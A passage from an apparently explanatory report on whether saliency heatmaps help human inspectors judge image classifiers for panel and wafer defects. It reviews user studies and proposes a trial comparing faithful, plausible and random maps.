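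Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features it detected there. As evidence, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. If this holds for defects, a heatmap could help an engineer notice that a classifier uses the edge of the picture, but not why it labels one long cluster of failed dies "Scratch" and another "Edge-Loc". Even when a classifier relies on a shortcut, its heatmaps may not lead people to reject it, as Adebayo and colleagues found with dog photographs.

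Deletion scores did not predict which heatmaps helped. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so this doesn't prove that faithfulness is irrelevant to users. But a factory can't use deletion scores to choose the most useful heatmap.

### Why the results differ

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image classifiers and found that many reported no benefit, or even harm. Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. Heatmaps usually helped people judge the image only if the AI was right, and usually helped them judge the AI only if it was wrong. The choice of heatmap method made little difference.

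The radiologists fit this pattern, since they judged images and gained by accepting more of the model's correct calls. The Siemens workers are a partial exception. They also overruled more of the model's wrong calls, perhaps because they could check each highlighted spot against a reference board, whereas radiologists have no equivalent for a patient's chest. Panel inspectors often have a reference because the circuitry repeats, but mura is harder to check this way.

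Other medical evidence is also mixed. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI support reported positive outcomes, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. Comparisons with unaided people cannot show what a heatmap adds to the AI's answer.

### No trial found with panel or wafer reviewers

A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested heatmaps on people who review panels or wafers. In the closest recent work on factory inspection, *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection* (2026), Aharari observed and interviewed operators on food production lines, who wanted a clear verdict with the evidence available when needed. Aharari proposes showing only the verdict when the AI's confidence is above about 0.9, and adding the evidence automatically when it is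 below about 0.6 or when a mistake would be costly. Aharari outlines how to test this with operators but reports no results from such a test.

In their abstract on text explanations for TFT-LCD display experts, Lee and colleagues do not mention testing the experts' decisions. For wafers, Jia and colleagues argue that AI in factories should support human validation, but in their audit they tested networks rather than people.

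### A trial with faithful and merely plausible maps

A display maker could test whether reviewers benefit from a heatmap being faithful or only from its pointing to the defect. The test would use the shortcut network from the dry run described earlier, which learned from photographs where every scratch, but no particle, came with a small bright mark. An engineer would first add or remove the mark and alter the defect to find three useful kinds of photographs where it is clear what determined the network's label.

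| Photograph | Network's label | Label depends on | Faithful map highlights | Plausible map highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch without mark | Scratch | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Scratch with mark | Scratch | Mark | Mark | Defect |
| Particle with mark | Scratch | Mark | Mark | Defect |

The engineer draws both the faithful and the plausible map by hand, with the same colours, size and soft edges, so that reviewers cannot tell them apart by style. Drawing them by hand also avoids relying on a heatmap method that may be unfaithful. Reviewers are randomly divided into three groups, who see the faithful maps, the plausible maps or no maps. All three groups see the network's label.

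The reviewers first name the defect in each photograph. If the maps help mainly by showing them where to look, the group with plausible maps should do best. When a faithful map highlights the mark, the group that sees it might even do worse than the group with no maps, as happened with the misplaced boxes.

A reviewer could overrule a wrong label without understanding the network. A faithful map could prompt this by revealing that the network used an irrelevant mark, but a plausible map could also prompt it by drawing attention to a round particle labelled "scratch". The reviewers therefore also predict the network's labels for new photographs shown without maps, as in the study by Colin and colleagues. Only the faithful maps show that the mark matters, so if the group given them predicted better, that would be evidence that the maps had taught reviewers what the network relies on. A fourth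 group, given maps that highlight random places, would show whether any coloured map makes people look more carefully.

The trial needs many more wrong labels than the five in each of Senoner and colleagues' experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overruling from 50% to 60%, each group would need to make about 390 independent judgements of wrong labels. That would take about 20 reviewers per group if each person saw 20 wrong labels, but nearly 80 if each saw five. More reviewers would be needed if each person's judgements tend to go the same way.
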